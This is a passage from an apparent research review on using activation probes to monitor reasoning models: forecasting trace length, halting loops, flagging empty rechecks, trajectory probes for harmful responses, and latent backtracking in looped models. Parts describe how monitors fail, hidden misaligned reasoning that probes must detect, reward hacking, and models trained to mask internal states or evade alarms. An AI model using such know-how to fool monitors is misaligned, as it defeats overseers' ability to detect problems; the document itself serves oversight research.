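Models that have not been trained to report their internal states give mixed results. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that steering models along directions for emotional states changed their numerical ratings of those states as expected, which suggests that the ratings depend on the states. But asking for a rating also disturbed the states, so a test of progress reports would have to measure the model's internal estimate of its progress before asking about it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a "pain" state that changed models' behaviour and could still be decoded where they formed their answers. The models almost never reported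 this state more often than in matched controls, although they could learn to name it without error.

A negative result could also come from steering along the wrong direction. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the directions that changed risk-taking differed from those that changed what models said about it. Similarly, steering along a direction that controls length might leave a model's reports unchanged even if those reports depend on an estimate held elsewhere, so researchers would need to try several directions.

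A positive result still would not show how the report arises. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without that dependence running through text the model has already written. The model must also represent that it is in that state, not just translate the state directly into words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that models meet this last condition in a functional sense when they report whether and where someone has altered their activations. But noticing an alteration is a different task from reading an estimate that arose naturally.

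Researchers could adapt Tang and colleagues' training by setting a length probe's reading to random values and teaching the model to report those values. Success would show that a model can learn to read the probe's direction, but not that its reports depended on that direction before training.

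## What these signals could offer oversight

People who oversee AI systems rely heavily on written reasoning, and they may soon have less of it to read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that new models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to pretraining, since models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down.

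A model's operator can read its activations even when it writes little, but a progress probe is not a substitute for written reasoning. If the model does most of its work without writing it down and then writes a short trace, the probe's estimate could be accurate without revealing anything about that work to an overseer.

### Four uses, at different stages

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Signals about pace could help with this in at least four ways, some much better supported by evidence than others.

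| Use | What researchers have tested | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Telling an overseer how long a run will last | The size of forecasting errors | Showing that overseers make better decisions with a forecast |
| Halting loops | Detecting loops and cutting them off | Warning early with few false alarms |
| Flagging rechecks that no internal change accompanies | Average links between visible rechecks and probe readings | The flag itself |
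| Directing attention to shifts in the expected course | Jumps in estimated length at "Wait" | Showing that reviewers find more problems |

Predicting how long a reasoning trace will be could help someone decide whether to wait for a run or inspect it, but current progress probes are too inaccurate for this until late in a trace. If a fraction p of the trace is complete at token t, then t(1 − p)/p tokens remain. Suppose a probe estimates p as 0.5 at token 5,000 and could be off by 0.2 in either direction, which is roughly the average error of Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues' probes in their smaller models. The run then has between about 2,100 and 11,700 tokens left. For coding agents, a probe would also have to outperform TokenCast, which forecasts token use without reading activations.

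Halting loops is the application closest to practical use. Classifiers detect loops under way almost perfectly, but a simple search for repeated text might do the same. The early alarms from Duan and colleagues went off in about a quarter to a third of normal traces.

The third use is to flag passages where "Wait, let me double-check" probably doesn't reflect real doubt. Software would compare an answer probe's readings before and after the recheck and flag the passage if they hardly differed. Boppana and colleagues found fewer turning points in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high, which makes the idea plausible, but only on average across traces. A careful check that finds no error would also leave the readings unchanged, so the flag is better suited to collapsing the passage in a display than to deleting it or stopping the run.

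Directing attention matters most when a run is too long for anyone to read in full. One way to do it would be to score each point by how far the forecast has departed from a steady countdown,

sₜ = |L̂ₜ − L̂ₜ₋ₖ + k|

where L̂ₜ is the estimated remaining length at token t and k is the number of tokens since the earlier estimate. If the estimate falls from 3,000 to 2,900 over 100 tokens, the score is 0. If it rises to 3,400, the score is 500, and a reviewer would see that passage first.

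The jumps that Merzouk and colleagues measured came mostly at "Wait", so a search for such words might find the same passages as the score. A useful trial would be to plant errors in long runs and give reviewers the same number of passages chosen by the score, by a word search, or at random. The score would be worth using if reviewers found more of the errors with it than with the other two methods.

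### False alarms when stalls are rare

The false-alarm problem in forecasting backtracks gets worse for rarer events. If 1% of 10,000 runs stall, an alarm that catches 80% of the stalled runs but also goes off in 5% of the others would flag 80 stalled runs and 495 that didn't stall.

| | Stalled runs | Normal runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
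| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of runs that stall, d the share of stalled runs that the alarm catches, and f the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be correct here, f would have to fall to about 0.8%. With the rates that Duan and colleagues report for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (74% of loops caught early and 24% false alarms), only 3% of alarms would be correct if 1% of runs looped.

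An alarm that is usually wrong can still help a human reviewer find stalled runs. The 575 flagged runs contain 80 stalls, while a random sample of the same size would contain about six. Stopping every flagged run automatically is harder to justify. If stopping a stalled run saves 30,000 tokens and wrongly stopping a normal one wastes 5,000, the operator saves 2.4 million tokens and wastes about 2.5 million.

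The 5% in this example applies to a whole run. A monitor that checks a run at 50 points has 50 chances to raise a false alarm, so if the errors were independent, each check could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.1%. Readings within a run are correlated, so the allowed rate is higher than that. Still, a threshold chosen for single checks will produce more false alarms in long runs than in short ones.

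### Using the whole history of a probe's readings

An overseer could also use the history of a probe's readings instead of acting on a single one. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly for safety, by predicting whether a model's final response would be harmful. The reasoning text alone was not always reliable, because in 3–12% of cases, depending on the model and data, an automatic classifier judged the reasoning safe but the response was harmful.

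The experiments used seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and six evaluation datasets, four on harmful content and two on mathematics. At each token, the probe turns the activations at several layers into a few hundred numbers per layer. It keeps the highest value each number has reached so far and combines these values into a probability pₜ. The static probe uses only the last pₜ. The trajectory is the whole sequence of pₜ values over the prompt and the reasoning.

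In a made-up example, one trace has readings of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. The static probe gives both the same score because they end at the same value, but the sequence also shows that the second rose to 0.9 and then fell by 0.7.

The researchers calculated 55 such features. They include the average, peak, variance and trend of the readings, the average for each third of the trace, and the jump where the reasoning begins. Others measure how long the readings stay above a threshold and how often they cross their own average. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicted the outcome from these features.

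Training a probe on each of the four safety datasets and testing it on all four, in seven models, gave 112 combinations. The table groups them by how well the static probe did. Gains are in AUROC points, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 is 10 points.

| AUROC of static probe | Combinations | Average gain from trajectory | Improved | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | 21.7 | 34 | 0 |
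| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | 6.8 | 27 | 0 |
| 0.80 or above | 49 | 0.0 | 28 | 14 |

The 21.7-point gain is therefore an average over the cases where the static probe did worst. Where the static probe already did well, the trajectory added nothing on average. Some of the weak probes were worse than chance. In Gemma 4 12B, a probe trained on one safety dataset, WildGuardMix, had an AUROC of 0.31 on another, Aegis. Reversing its predictions would have raised this to 0.69. The trajectory classifier reached 0.80, so a reversal could account for 39 points of the 49-point improvement.

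The trajectory classifier also had better training labels, which were based on what each model did, while the static probe's labels came with the datasets. On the WildGuardMix test set, the average AUROC over the seven models was 0.918 for the static probe and 0.964 for the trajectory classifier. But a static probe trained on each model's own behaviour averaged 0.960, so most of the gain on that test set could come from the labels rather than the shape of the trajectory.

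The study was motivated by harmful responses that follow safe-looking reasoning, and neither method caught most of them. With thresholds set to give 5% false alarms, the static probe caught 38% of 508 such responses and the trajectory classifier caught 42%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

A monitor could give an early warning of harmfulness. With the prompt and only the first 5% of the reasoning, the average AUROC for harmfulness was 0.91, compared with 0.94 for the full trace. However, a monitor can't tell when a running trace has reached 5% of its final length. Chrabąszcz and colleagues recommend reading a fraction of the expected trace, because trace lengths vary so much, particularly in mathematics. A monitor built this way would need to forecast the trace's length, so the pace signals could help even if overseers never look at them directly.

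Probes that kept the highest values across tokens predicted harm with an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.72 for probes that used only the latest token. But this kind of pooling would work poorly for flagging empty rechecks, because a late recheck can't change the reading unless it pushes at least one stored value above its earlier peak. Averaging over all tokens has a similar problem, since a 200-token recheck at the end of a 10,000-token trace makes up only 2% of the average. Flagging rechecks would need a probe that gives recent tokens more weight.

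The most useful features also depended on the task. For harmfulness, they mainly described where the readings ended up, and for mathematical errors, how much the readings fluctuated. Researchers could calculate the same features from a probe's estimates of remaining length, but would still have to find out which patterns indicate trouble.

### Backtracking without words

In some experimental models, the activations are the only record of the reasoning. Looped models pass their activations through the same layers several times before producing each token, so they can do extra computation without writing more text. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) looked for backtracking in Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters.

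Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, so its output layers can convert the activations after any pass into probabilities for the next token. These probabilities show, without a separate probe, what the model would answer if it stopped there. Cui and Ye gave the model 260 four-option questions and recorded the probability of every option after each of 30 passes. They repeated each question with 25 different orderings of the options.

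In one example, the model was told that starfish aren't fish and asked what they are. It first gave the options similar probabilities, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

Cui and Ye counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three passes and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases when all the wrong options were plausible. The new answer was right in 52% of backtracks, and accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a backtrack than in cases without one. The 34% is presumably a relative difference, which puts accuracy without a backtrack at about 39%, because a gap of 34 percentage points would put it at 18%, which is worse than guessing.

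In 72% of backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so none of the reported backtracks abandoned a correct answer. If Cui and Ye left such cases out, backtracking would look more helpful than it is. Comparing the model's accuracy before and after every backtrack, including those that abandoned correct answers, would show the net benefit.

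The experiment also gives something like a measure of pace. The model's probabilities took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated to the question. When the researchers removed the correct answer, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 passes. An overseer might use a similar pattern as a sign that a model has stalled, although a multiple-choice question is much simpler than an open-ended task.

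Huginn may also be unusual. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight looped models. In six of them, the leading candidate after the first pass was already the final one for 76–89% of answer tokens. In Huginn, this was true of only 33%, and it took 8 to 11 passes to reach 90%. The leading candidate switched about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones. These figures cover every token in an answer, many of which are easy to predict, so they don't rule out backtracking on the few tokens that decide the answer.

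The trained stopping signal in some looped models lags behind the choice of token. Olszowiec and colleagues found that the signal came three to four passes after the choice was final in the Ouro models and nearly 17 passes after it in LoopUS. Written reasoning has a similar problem in Qwen3-4B, where the end-of-thinking token does not track whether the answer has settled.

Other models reason by feeding activations back in as input in place of words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that this approach leaves no directly readable trace. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) tested whether probes can detect misaligned reasoning in such models. In one condition, more than 91% of outputs were morally acceptable even though the hidden reasoning remained distinct and misaligned. Linear probes trained on cases where the behaviour visibly differed also worked on cases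 where it looked the same. The signal was strongest in the early steps, so a monitor might detect a problem before the model answers. The study covered only social reasoning in one kind of model.

### Access, new tasks and further training

The developer can run the probe and give users only its result, such as a progress estimate or an alarm, so users don't need access to activations. This need not take much compute, since the probes that Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained have 46 to 86 million parameters, about 1% or less of the size of the models they monitor. Outside evaluators would still need access to the activations, or at least to test results, to check that the alarms work.

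Nearly all the evidence on length and progress comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which are far weaker than the strongest systems now in use. Boppana and colleagues used probes to read answers from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so probes can work in much larger models. This makes it more plausible that length probes would work in them too, but predicting length is different from reading an answer and needs its own test.

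Most of the tests also use mathematics problems, where a trace has a clear end and an answer that researchers can check. Probes have worked in other settings. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect when a model is exploiting its reward instead of doing the task as intended. But an agent's remaining work is harder to forecast, because the length of a run can depend on the results of tools the agent hasn't yet used. The agent's activations can't contain those results, though they may contain an expectation about them.

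A probe may also fail when the tasks change. In five of the seven models that Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested, trajectory features gave no gain when transferred from one mathematics dataset to the other. On Aegis, a harmful-content dataset, static probes trained on WildGuardMix had AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.88, and retraining only the trajectory classifier on Aegis raised the range to 0.85–0.93. This required labelled examples from Aegis, and the retrained classifier did worse than the static probe on WildGuardMix in five of the seven models.

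Training a probe to forecast pace needs no human labelling, because the length of each run is known once it finishes. An operator can compare the forecasts with the actual lengths and retrain the probe. Labels for stalls or useful rechecks would still require human judgement or extra rollouts.

Further training could change or remove the signal. If a developer rewards a model for not triggering an alarm, the model may learn to produce low readings without behaving any better. Chrabąszcz and colleagues warn that adversaries could use the features in their study to train models that mask their internal states. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the alarm out of the reward and retesting the probe after every update, although ordinary training could still shift the activations.

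Training can also make a signal more useful, as Brown and colleagues showed with the end-of-thinking token. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that explicit training made models easier to monitor through their written reasoning, but leaves open how well the gains last under continued training. Developers would have to test separately whether similar training preserves information in activations.

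Using an alarm to stop runs would also remove some of the evidence needed to check the alarm. If an operator halts a run at token 5,000, they can't observe whether it would have recovered at token 6,000. To keep measuring false alarms, the operator would have to let a random sample of flagged runs continue, with limits on their token use and permitted actions.
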